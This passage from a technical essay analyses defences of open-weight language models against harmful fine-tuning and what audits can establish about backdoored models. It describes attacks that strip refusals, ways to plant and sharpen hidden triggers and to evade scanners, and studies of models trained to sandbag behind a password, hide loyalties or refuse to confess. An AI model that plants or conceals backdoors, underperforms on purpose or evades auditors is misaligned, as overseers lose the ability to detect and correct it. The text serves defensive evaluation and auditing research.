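At least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. The most effective kind, which trains the model on harmful examples phrased like jailbreaks, averaged 0.84 and scored highest on 14 models. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was almost as effective, averaging 0.82. Size gave no protection in smaller tests, where models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.86 and 0.93.

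TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, the clearest effect among the five defended versions. But the TAR model fails the stability condition, because it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The low starting score also weakens the test of usefulness, because an attacked TAR model had to keep only 90% of it.

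Hossain and colleagues also ran their own tests of seven defences on three models, with similar results. They then tried a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. After its settings were tuned against this attack, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no tuned defence kept the score below 0.82. Booster may therefore be useful to a provider who can enforce such limits, but it offers little protection for published weights.

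The search ran 360 trials per model, which makes these results a better guide to what a determined attacker could do than a single run would be. A definition should count that search as part of the attacker's budget. The tests cover only defences meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, so they don't show how well filtering works.

### Attacks that need no training

Hitting time is measured in updates, so a family of gradient-based attacks excludes attackers who get harmful answers without training. The immunization conditions also exclude attackers who edit the weights directly, because the conditions cover only supervised fine-tuning.

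Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, measured how much this omission matters. They tested TAR and a second defence, SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, against two attacks that need little compute and no gradient training. Success rates against the defended models rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the benchmark. TAR held up better than SEAM. On one set of harmful questions, the stronger attack succeeded 26% of the time against TAR and 73% against SEAM.

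Kuo and colleagues argue that pretrained models already contain much of the knowledge an attacker wants, so the attacker often needs only to stop the refusals. Defences against fine-tuning tend to be designed for an attacker who has to teach the model something harmful. A certificate that such a model withstands 10,000 updates could be valid and still give its developer little information about the risk of release. An adversary model for published weights should therefore allow any change to the weights or to how the model is run, and should limit the attacker's total resources rather than only the number of updates.

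Filtering has an advantage here because a model can't reveal knowledge it never acquired. But O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. None of the defences they tested, including combinations of filtering with other safeguards, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it relevant documents. As they note, someone who can find those documents could also read them without the model, so this attacker's gain depends on how much the model adds to them.

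## Rewriting a published threat model as a security game

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for companies that let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data. Its threat model, three short paragraphs of prose, is clearer than many, but rewriting it with the template for adversary models shows how many decisions it still leaves to the reader.

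### The published version

The attacker is a customer who uploads a dataset for an ordinary task in which a fraction p of the examples are harmful requests with compliant answers. The attacker controls only the uploaded data. It wants a model that gives harmful answers on request but still performs the stated task, so that a provider who checks only task performance notices nothing. The provider acts only during safety training, before any customer arrives, so it has to make the model resistant without seeing the uploaded data or knowing p.

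The defence combines two earlier methods. Vaccine trains a model to stay safe when its internal representations shift, and Booster simulates a harmful update and makes the model less sensitive to it. Akram and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with Vaccine, with Booster and with both, then fine-tuned each version on 500 harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, every version refused all ten test prompts. Afterwards, the Vaccine version refused three, the Booster version five and the combined version two. But the combined version had the best OpenAI moderation score, where lower is safer (0.315, against 0.411 for Vaccine and 0.401 for Booster).

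The experiment doesn't match the threat model. The attack data contained no ordinary task examples, so p was 1 and there was no stated task to measure. Akram and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they used few prompts, had no undefended model for comparison, and tested an attacker who didn't adapt to the defence.

### Filling the blanks

The numbers in the last column are illustrative, and a provider would set its own.

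| Question | Threat-model section | Rewritten game |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the dataset? | Open | At most 10,000 examples |
| What share is harmful? | A fraction p, unknown to the provider | The attacker's choice |
| Who sets the learning rate? | Open | The attacker, between 10^-6 and 10^-4 |
| Does the attacker know the defence? | Open | Yes, except for its random choices |
| How many attempts? | Open | Ten, with 1,000 queries after each |
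| How much harm counts? | Open | Harmful answers to more than 20% of 500 requests |
| Who grades the answers? | Open | People, or an automated grader with known error rates |
| How well must the task go? | "Still performing the stated task" | At least 90% of the accuracy from honest fine-tuning |
| What is the baseline? | Open | The same game with honest uploads only |

The fraction p can't serve as a budget because the attacker writes the whole upload, and the provider can't limit p without inspecting the data, which the threat model rules out. The attacker's only reason not to set p to 1 is the need to perform the stated task. The provider can limit the size of the upload, so the rewritten game uses that limit as the budget.

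The 90% figure follows Hossain and colleagues, who allowed at most a 10% loss of capability in their tampering tests. When they allowed 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, most noticeably for two small Qwen models. A paper that omits this limit therefore can't be compared with one that states it.

### The finished definition

The parties are a provider, a customer who attacks, and an independent tester. The system is Llama-2-7B after safety training, and the stated task is answering school mathematics questions.

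1. The provider carries out safety training with fresh random choices and obtains a model M. The attacker knows the method, its settings and the kind of data used, but not the random choices or the weights.
2. The attacker uploads up to 10,000 examples with any content. It picks a learning rate between 10^-6 and 10^-4 and between one and three passes through the data.
3. The provider fine-tunes a fresh copy of M on the upload in batches of four, without inspecting the data. The attacker may then send the resulting model up to 1,000 queries.
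4. The attacker may repeat steps 2 and 3 until it has ten models, changing the upload in the light of what it has learned. It submits one model, and may add a text of up to 50 words for the tester to put before each harmful request.
5. The tester draws 500 harmful requests and 1,000 mathematics questions that neither side has seen, and puts each to the submitted model once.
6. The attacker wins if more than 20% of the answers to the harmful requests are both harmful and competent by a written human standard, and the model's accuracy in mathematics is at least 90% of the reference. The reference is the average accuracy of copies of M fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary mathematics examples.

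The baseline is the highest probability of winning that an attacker can achieve by uploading only ordinary mathematics examples drawn at random from a public collection. The attacker's advantage is its probability of winning minus this baseline. The defence meets the definition if the baseline is at most 5% and no attacker within the game's limits has an advantage above five percentage points. The probabilities cover every random choice in the game, including those in safety training.

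The definition assumes that the provider follows the steps honestly and that the tester's requests stay secret. It excludes attackers who hold the weights, because they face none of these limits. It also excludes the provider's checks on uploads and finished models, because Akram and colleagues study what safety training can achieve without those checks. There is no auditor. The limits allow at most 7,500 updates per attempt, so an attack with a hitting time above that can't win.

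Step 4 includes the optional text to cover backdoors. Without it, a model that refuses plain requests but complies after a trigger would count as a success for the defence. An ordinary jailbreak might also fit into 50 words, but the baseline attacker may use it too, so it doesn't add to the advantage.

### Working the numbers

Suppose M gives harmful answers to 4% of the requests before fine-tuning, and the submitted model gives them to 58%. That is 290 harmful answers out of 500, above the threshold of 100. Suppose also that the reference accuracy in mathematics is 80%, so the submitted model needs 72%. If it scores 75%, the attacker wins. An upload that raised harmful compliance from 4% to 18% would lose, even though it more than quadrupled the rate.

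With 500 requests, the sampling error on 58% is about four percentage points either way. Ten requests would be too few for this threshold, because a model with a true rate of 10% would exceed it in about 7% of tests, and one with a true rate of 30% would stay within it in about 38%.

Grading errors matter less here than they do when harmful answers are very rare. If 58% of the submitted model's answers are harmful, a grader that flags 90% of harmful answers and 3% of harmless ones would flag 53% of them on average. If 20% are harmful, it would flag 20.4%, because the harmful answers it misses and the harmless ones it flags nearly cancel out.

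One win doesn't refute the provider's claim, which allows the attacker to win up to 10% of games. Two wins in two independent games would be much stronger evidence against it, because a defence that met the definition would lose both at most 1% of the time.

### Repeated attempts

If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of ten runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Two papers could therefore correctly report 30% and 97% for the same attack, one giving the success rate per run and the other per ten runs.

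The chance of any success in ten runs is below 5% only if the success rate per run is below about 0.5%. Confirming this for a single attack with 95% confidence takes about 584 runs without a success. Akram and colleagues trained and attacked about ten models in three hours on one processor. At that pace, 584 runs would take about a week, though larger uploads would take longer.

The 97% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that a certain upload always works on 30% of safety-trained models and never works on the other 70%. The probability that at least one of ten attempts on the same model succeeds is then 30%, the same as for a single attempt. A tester who runs safety training once and attacks the result a hundred times learns about only one model, so the test has to repeat step 1 as well.

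Real attempts often fall between these extremes. When Kuo and colleagues attacked a defended model, one randomly chosen configuration of their attack succeeded on 4% of harmful requests, and at least one of ten configurations succeeded on 26%. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 34%.

A limit of ten attempts also gives little protection if the attacker can open new accounts, or if many attackers try at once. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) makes a similar criticism of the classic definitions of encryption and signatures, which consider a single user. An attack that breaks one user's security with probability ε can often target n users with about the same effort, and then breaks at least one with probability close to nε when nε is small. If each of 100 malicious customers has an independent 1% chance of winning, the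 chance that at least one wins is about 63%.

### Checks on a draft

A draft definition can be wrong even when every field is filled in. The writer can look for a sign of each of these faults before running the full experiment.

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| A trivial attack wins | An attacker wins by uploading nothing harmful or by ruining the model |
| No attack could win | The strongest known attack loses even against an undefended model |
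| The attacker may not respond to the defence | Every attack in the test is older than the defence |
| Readers would score a run differently | Two people apply the written rules to the same answers and disagree about who won |
| The result covers a different object | The tested or proved version differs from the deployed one, and nobody has checked whether this matters |

An attacker could win trivially if the game counted any harmfulness score above 0.5 out of 1 as a win. Hossain and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering, so an attacker could beat that model by doing nothing. Repeated attempts can also produce trivial wins, though less visibly. Suppose honest fine-tuning pushes a model over the threshold 2% of the time. If the baseline allowed one run and the attacker had ten, the attacker could upload honest data ten times and win about 18% of the time,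 for an apparent advantage of 16 percentage points. The baseline attacker in the finished definition therefore gets ten attempts too.

**Unreachable winning conditions.** *Breaking provably secure systems* (2010) describes a formula that a developer believed captured the security of an operating system. The formula was a theorem of set theory that held for every function, so proving it established nothing about the system. The keyword score used by Akram and colleagues could have caused a similar problem. It adds ten points for each word in an answer that appears on a list of harm-related terms. A refusal that contains "harmful", "illegal" and "address" scores 30, while a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words scores 0. The average score stayed between 19 and 32 for every method and setting, so if winning had required a score of 50, every defence would have looked unbreakable. Akram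 and colleagues explain this flaw and rely mainly on the moderation score.

**Attackers who can't respond.** In research on adversarial examples, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how the defence works and no restrictions beyond the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the evaluation needs a new attack that accounts for the change.

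Trying to adapt an attack to a defence isn't always enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated. An automated search like TamperBench's varies the settings of known attacks, so it gives a minimum estimate of what a person who studies the defence could do.

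*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also recommends counting the best attack on each input. If one attack fools a classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can use both always succeeds. The finished definition is too lenient because a real customer with ten models could send each request to all of them. A stricter version would let the attacker submit all ten models.

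Cryptographers have made the same mistake. The standard security definitions for encryption let an attacker submit whole messages and see them encrypted. Some smart cards encrypt a message block by block and return each block at once, so an attacker can choose each block after seeing the previous one encrypted. Koblitz and Menezes describe how Joux, Martinet and Valette used this ability to break schemes with valid security proofs.

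Akram and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains any of eight phrases, including "illegal" and "harmful". Most human readers would call an answer harmful if it warned that something is illegal and then explained how to do it, but this rule would count it as a refusal. Established definitions can be ambiguous too. In 2009, Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz found discrepancies between versions of a standard definition of encryption security that cryptographers had treated as settled.

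A security proof can analyze a different protocol from the one in use. Koblitz and Menezes give the example of Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices exchange public values, each a point with coordinates x and y, and then display a six-digit number for their owner to compare. In 2009 Lindell proved the security of a version in which the number depended on both coordinates, but in the standard it depended only on x. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker could replace y with zero without changing the displayed numbers. In a quarter of cases, both devices then adopted a key that the attacker knew.

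The fine-tuning experiment has this fault as well. Its attacker was stronger than a stealthy one in some ways, because all its data was harmful and it didn't have to preserve the model's performance on a task, but weaker in others, because it had only 500 examples, fixed settings and one attempt. The results therefore give neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often an attacker would win the rewritten game.

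### The dispute over provable security

Koblitz and Menezes began their criticism with *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), which the *Journal of Cryptology* published in a new category of position papers. According to the journal's *Editor's Note* (2007), some cryptographers thought it unsuitable for the journal. Koblitz and Menezes say they object to the hype around proofs, not to proofs themselves, because people who hear that a system is "provably secure" may stop looking for weaknesses. They would rather drop the term and call such proofs "arguments".

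One of their examples is the signature forgery game of Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, which considers only forgeries under the honest signer's public key. Some schemes that are secure in this sense still let an attacker create a new key pair under which someone else's existing signature is also valid. If the players in an online lottery sign their chosen numbers, Bob could wait for the draw, create a key that fits Alice's winning signature and claim the prize. In 2015 researchers found an attack of this kind on a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. The attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any website, but the designers fixed the protocol before deployment.

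Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called the critics' claims "utterly wrong". Attackers usually do what the designer didn't expect, so a designer's intuition is least reliable about the attacks that matter most. When a scheme with a proof fails, Goldreich argues, the definition is usually inadequate and needs to be improved. Barak, in *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, also defends precise definitions, but concedes that the difficulty of modelling attacks is inherent to cryptography. Katz (2007), in *The Koblitz Controversy*, rejects the critics' conclusions but grants that their earlier papers contained some valid points.

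The two sides also disagree about proofs that give weak numerical guarantees. Cryptographers call a reduction loose if it turns a fast attack into a much slower algorithm for solving the hard problem. A theorem with a loose reduction may guarantee nothing for keys of practical size. Koblitz and Menezes cite MQDSS, a signature scheme whose designers backed it with an asymptotic proof and chose parameters intended to make breaking it take 2^128 operations. An attack published in 2019 needed about 2^95, roughly nine billion times fewer, without contradicting the proof.

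Damgård, in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, replies that even a loose reduction rules out attacks that bypass the hard problem. Bleichenbacher broke an older RSA encryption standard by exploiting a design flaw, without solving the RSA problem. A reduction to that problem, however loose, would have excluded such an attack. Both points are correct. A designer can't use a loose reduction to choose key lengths, but can use it to find mistakes in the design.

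The history of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, gives some support to each side. In 2001 Krawczyk proved that its method of combining encryption and authentication was secure, in a model that left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a standard length. Two years later, researchers recovered parts of messages by observing how servers responded to incorrect padding. A 2011 paper proved a revised version secure, assuming that servers don't reveal why they reject a message. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson broke that version by measuring small timing differences. As the critics say, the proofs didn't protect users from attacks outside their models. But the 2011 paper had stated its assumption, so readers could see what an attacker might exploit.

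This favours Goldreich and Barak on method, and Koblitz and Menezes on how to describe the results. The case for modest language is stronger for fine-tuning defences, which usually have no proof. A provider whose defence withstood all 40 attacks it tested should publish the game and report that result, without calling the model secure.

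## What an audit of a finished model can establish

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a finished model has to name the attacker as well as the tests in any written claim, because the same result can nearly rule out one kind of attacker and give no information about another. The theorems on undetectable backdoors limit what the auditor can claim, but less than people might expect.

### What the undetectability theorems forbid

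In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a planted backdoor. This is good advice for a buyer, but the theorems behind it are narrower. Each shows that, for a certain training method, someone can plant a certain type of backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect. An auditor could therefore state that, if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient test of the weights can rule out a backdoor in a classifier built on random Fourier features. It would be wrong to state that all backdoors are undetectable, because attackers also plant crude ones that simple tests catch. The theorems also don't estimate how often anyone plants a backdoor, so they are no evidence that a particular model contains one.

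The white-box theorems require special features, such as cosine features, a fixed random first layer or obfuscated code, which ordinary language models lack. AISI lists as an open problem whether a more general method exists that imposes less structure on the network. An auditor who holds the weights of an ordinary language model therefore has no theorem showing that the search is hopeless, and none guaranteeing that it will succeed.

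An auditor who can only query a system should never certify that it has no backdoor. The signature backdoor works in any classifier, and the operator of a chatbot could get the same effect with ordinary code that checks each prompt for a valid signature. No feasible number of queries would reveal either one.

Undetectability is defined relative to an honest training process, so an audit claim should name that process. If the agreed training data already contain poisoned examples, a model trained exactly as agreed counts as honestly trained, even though it has a backdoor.

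How much a clean test should reassure an auditor follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of tampering after a pass = odds before × (chance that a tampered model passes) / (chance that an honest model passes).

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a contractor tampered with the model. If all untampered models and half of tampered ones pass a test, a pass lowers the auditor's estimate to about 5%. If the backdoor is undetectable, tampered and untampered models are almost equally likely to pass, so the estimate should stay at about 10% after any feasible amount of testing.

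### The arithmetic of random testing

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, an auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that limit is 0.1%. At a rate just below 0.1%, a service that answers a million requests a day would fail almost a thousand times a day.

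The limit applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the tests. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models misbehaved in about 70% of new conversations that met the secret condition. Yet when the auditor didn't know which politician the models favoured, each black-box technique got 30 clean answers. Thirty clean answers limit the rate on one technique's prompts to about 10%, which is compatible with 70% on other prompts. The 10% is also too low, because the 30 answers came from ten prompts used three times each. If a model always reacted to a given prompt in the same way, there would be only ten independent tests, and the limit would be 26%.

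Developers' own reports involve similar numbers. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an automated auditor ran 16 scenarios 20 times each to test whether a model would weaken the controls on it. Twenty clean runs of one scenario would put an upper bound of about 14% on the rate in that scenario. If all 320 runs were clean, the upper bound on the average rate across scenarios would be about 0.9%, but the rate in a single scenario could still be much higher. The report appropriately limits its claim to how often a model takes such an opportunity "in a constructed scenario, as scored by a frontier model judge".

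Random testing is almost useless against a precise trigger. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit strings, so a million queries have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding a random 40-bit trigger. An even chance would take about 550 billion queries. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, each random token in a trigger adds 15 bits. An auditor could try every one-token trigger in an afternoon, but a three-token trigger has 45 bits.

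When a model learns a trigger from examples, other inputs can often activate the backdoor too. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tested random parts of it. In the smallest, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B using various names for Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%.

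An attacker can make a learned trigger more precise by adding near misses to the training data. These are conversations that resemble the triggering ones but don't meet the condition. One of Lamerton and Roger's models misbehaved in 22% of near misses when trained without them, and in 1.5% when trained with them. A signature check doesn't need this training because it rejects near misses by construction.

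### Backdoors that enter through labels

A theorem by Kaneko from October 2026 is based on this difference between learned and built-in triggers. It concerns attackers whose hidden rule V, which decides which inputs are triggers, enters the model only through the labels on training examples. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution D and labels triggers with the malicious answer and other inputs with a normal one. The architecture, starting weights and random choices made in training must not depend on V.

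The proof turns the attack itself into a method for learning V:

1. The attacker's training procedure takes m labelled examples and produces a model. Its backdoor fails to fire on a share ε₁ of triggers, and fires by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs.
2. Define a new rule h as follows. To classify an input, give it to this model, and answer "trigger" if the backdoor fires.
3. h disagrees with V only when the backdoor makes a mistake, so its error on D is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.
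4. The training procedure followed by h is therefore an efficient algorithm that learns V from m labelled examples.
5. An auditor with m labelled examples of their own can run the same algorithm and get a rule that is just as accurate.

For example, suppose an attacker needs 1,000 labelled examples to plant a backdoor that misses 4% of triggers and fires by mistake on 1% of other inputs. An auditor with 1,000 labelled examples can then expect to learn a rule that is wrong at most 4% of the time. Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn V from examples, no efficient attacker can plant it through labels, because a successful attack would itself be an efficient way to learn V.

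A secret key doesn't help this attacker. If the key arrives with the prompt, an auditor who sees complete inputs can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the theorem applies.

Kaneko tested this with two rules for deciding whether an input is a trigger. Each input is a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Both rules multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results and take the remainder after division by 1,024. The input is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. In the simple rule, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so only the number in one secret position matters. In the hard rule, all 16 weights are random, and a small change to any number can change the remainder by a large amount.

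The table gives the accuracy of the attacker's backdoor and of the auditor's reconstruction for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Example triggers | Simple rule, attacker | Simple rule, auditor | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

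The two rules were equally secret, so secrecy alone didn't stop the auditor. With the hard rule, the attacker's model memorised training examples without learning the rule. It sorted those it had trained on with an accuracy of 0.85 but did no better than guessing on new ones.

Kaneko also tried three earlier attacks and averaged the scores over four models. With Hidden Killer, whose trigger is a sentence structure, the attacker scored 0.86 and the auditor 0.84. With StyleBkd, whose trigger is a writing style, they scored 0.79 and 0.80. With BITE, whose trigger is a statistical pattern of words, they scored 0.90 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors rather than to resist reconstruction.

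### Where the auditor's triggers come from

The theorem assumes the auditor has a representative sample of labelled triggers, which is a strong assumption. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, an auditor with a few examples has already found it. The theorem is most useful after an incident, when logs contain many inputs that set off a model and investigators want to know what those inputs have in common. Before an incident, an auditor may have no triggers. Kaneko acknowledges this and treats getting the examples and learning the rule as separate problems.

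One of Kaneko's experiments measures how hard it is to get labelled examples when the auditor has no true labels. Each trigger was a set of one to ten phrases, all of which had to appear in the input. The auditor used Piccolo, a published search method, to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by running the backdoored model. With one or two phrases, this worked as well as true labels. With three to eight, the auditor needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact sentence that the backdoor produced, which a real auditor might not know.

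The computation an audit requires is another limitation. Rerunning the attacker's procedure is efficient in the technical sense, but if the poison entered during pretraining, the auditor would have to repeat the pretraining. Kaneko's auditors avoided this by training a model to answer yes or no, and needed at most about three times as many true labels as the attacker.

Examining a finished model also can't prove which channel its backdoor came through. An auditor who claims that a rule is recoverable must therefore assume that labels were the only route, and evidence for that assumption has to come from the training process.

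### What access to training adds

In the random-feature backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and the newer backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. An auditor who controls those numbers can therefore rule out these attacks without having to detect them.

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to keep a contractor from choosing the random numbers used in training. The client can supply the numbers, the contractor can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. In the simplest joint method, the contractor picks a random string and publishes a sealed commitment that prevents it from changing the string later. The client then publishes its own string, and the contractor opens the commitment. They combine the strings bit by bit, writing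 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. If either string is random, so is the result. A contractor who dislikes the result might refuse to open the commitment, so the contract should treat a refusal as a failed audit. The contractor should also fix the data and code before it can learn the result, or it could try many versions until it found one that suited the random numbers.

The client still needs to know that the contractor used these numbers. In principle, the contractor could prove cryptographically that the delivered weights result from running the agreed code on the agreed data with the agreed randomness. The client could check the proof with much less computation than repeating the training. But producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, as Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022. For the largest models, even a tenfold increase would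 be prohibitive, since it would turn a $100 million training run into a $1 billion one.

They considered a different limitation more serious. Verified training works if the client has a complete recipe and is buying only computing power, but not if it is also paying the contractor to design the recipe.

Spot checks take less computation than repeating the whole training run. Suppose the contractor saves the weights at 1,000 points during training and hands over every copy, and the auditor repeats the training between saves for 50 randomly chosen intervals. If the contractor tampered with 60 intervals, the auditor has about a 95% chance of repeating at least one of them. But a contractor who edits the weights directly needs to tamper with only one interval, and the auditor has a 5% chance of catching that.

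Neither proofs nor spot checks reveal poison in the agreed data, so the auditor also needs to examine the data itself. In the most heavily poisoned sample that Lamerton and Roger screened, the monitor gave its highest rating to five of about 12 poisoned conversations and two of about 88 harmless ones. At those rates, a monitor screening a million conversations, 250 of them poisoned, would flag about 100 poisoned conversations and 20,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read about 200 flagged conversations for each poisoned one they found. This would be affordable for an important model, though it wouldn't catch poison that looks harmless.

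### Blind tests of auditors

Many organisations get their models from outside and never see how they were trained. To test how well auditors do with only a finished model, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in one and see whether people or AI agents who haven't been told what it is can find it.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by researchers at UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, a red team made five models from Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them underperformed on purpose unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, spent 160 person-hours examining the models without being allowed to train them. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and mistaking all three benign models for underperformers.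 After another 80 person-hours, with training allowed, they got two right.

The auditors' score of one out of five doesn't show that they were worse than chance. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average, but it would give one or none about 19% of the time. The researchers state that with so few models and only one blue team, they can't offer any statistical guarantees. The game covered a developer who deliberately trains a model to fool evaluators, and underperformance trained in this way may be harder to detect than underperformance that arises by accident.

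*AuditBench* covers more models but uses an AI agent as the auditor. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and the researchers trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which has a second model write varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

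The agent's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. With the best tool, the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. A success rate from one kind of model therefore doesn't apply to another. Because every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, the results also don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

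### Scanning for triggers

Scanners, which search a model for backdoors automatically, work best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner that needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and records the model's output under 510 different settings. It then collects the most frequent fragments and tests whether any of them changes the model's attention and outputs as a trigger would.

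According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. Suppose 2% of the models on a download site have a backdoor. If all the backdoors are of the kind tested, a clean scan lowers the probability that a model has one from 2% to about 0.25%. If half are of a kind the scanner never detects, the probability falls only to about 1.1%. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, in which case the scanner would flag about 200 clean models in every thousand models scanned.

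Triggers that depend on meaning are much harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a planted backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner by letting the model write freely 512 times. Only one of the texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues gave the auditor the hidden action and looked for the circumstances that cause it, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

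Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their simplest method tested a list of about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, trying each on roughly 150 prompts. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger once it is on the list, but the researchers had put it there and knew where in the prompt it belonged. Gradient-based search, which they used to find triggers without a list, never found the real one and instead produced general-purpose jailbreaks.

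Most of these studies also test attackers who don't know about the scanner. Khilar's method, which found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, did worse on eight models trained with a penalty designed to defeat it. The trigger still ranked first at some individual location in the weights, but no longer ranked first overall. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, ask a suspect classifier to explain each label and check whether the explanation is based on the input. On four common families of attack, this worked better than the other detectors they compared. Attackers who disguised the explanations could still get past it, even after Liu and Zou added more checks.

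A scanner that flags every model can't be used to clear any of them. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner on 22 model files, some of which had hidden behaviour written directly into the weights. It labelled four of the five backdoored files "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean files. Tanveer presents the scanner as a way to decide which files to investigate first, and does not claim that it can approve a clean model.

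Finding a trigger that works doesn't prove that someone planted it. In *ToxScreen*, 97% of random tokens made one backdoored classifier label harmful prompts as safe, so the planted trigger hardly stood out. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on a multi-year US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors. They found that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers can exploit these much like planted ones. The programme had most success with methods that search for triggers. Methods that look for statistical anomalies in the weights were faster, but much less effective on large models. Reese and colleagues call the security of large language models an unsolved problem.

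### Wording the claim

An auditor should state which attack a claim covers, what access they had and the known error rates of the tests. The figures in the examples below are illustrative, except for the scanner's record.

| Evidence | Claim the auditor can sign | Claim the evidence doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| People found no harmful answers to 3,000 random requests from last month's logs | "With 95% confidence, the model gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of requests like last month's." | "The model doesn't give harmful answers." |
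| An automated auditor found no violations in 320 runs across 16 scenarios | "With 95% confidence, this auditor would find a violation in fewer than 1% of runs, averaged over these scenarios." | "The model won't try to weaken the controls on it." |
| A million queries to a supplier's system revealed nothing | "We found no backdoor. The supplier could have hidden one that queries can't reveal." | "The system has no backdoor." |
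| The Microsoft scanner flagged nothing | "A scanner that caught 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed outputs found none in this model. We did not test for triggers based on meaning." | "The model is 88% likely to be clean." |
| Tests of the weights of a random-feature classifier from an untrusted contractor found nothing | "The weights passed our tests, which can't exclude a backdoor planted through the random numbers." | "The contractor trained the model honestly." |
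| The same contractor used jointly generated random numbers and proved that it followed the recipe | "The contractor ran the agreed code on the agreed data, with random numbers it couldn't choose." | "The data contain no poison." |
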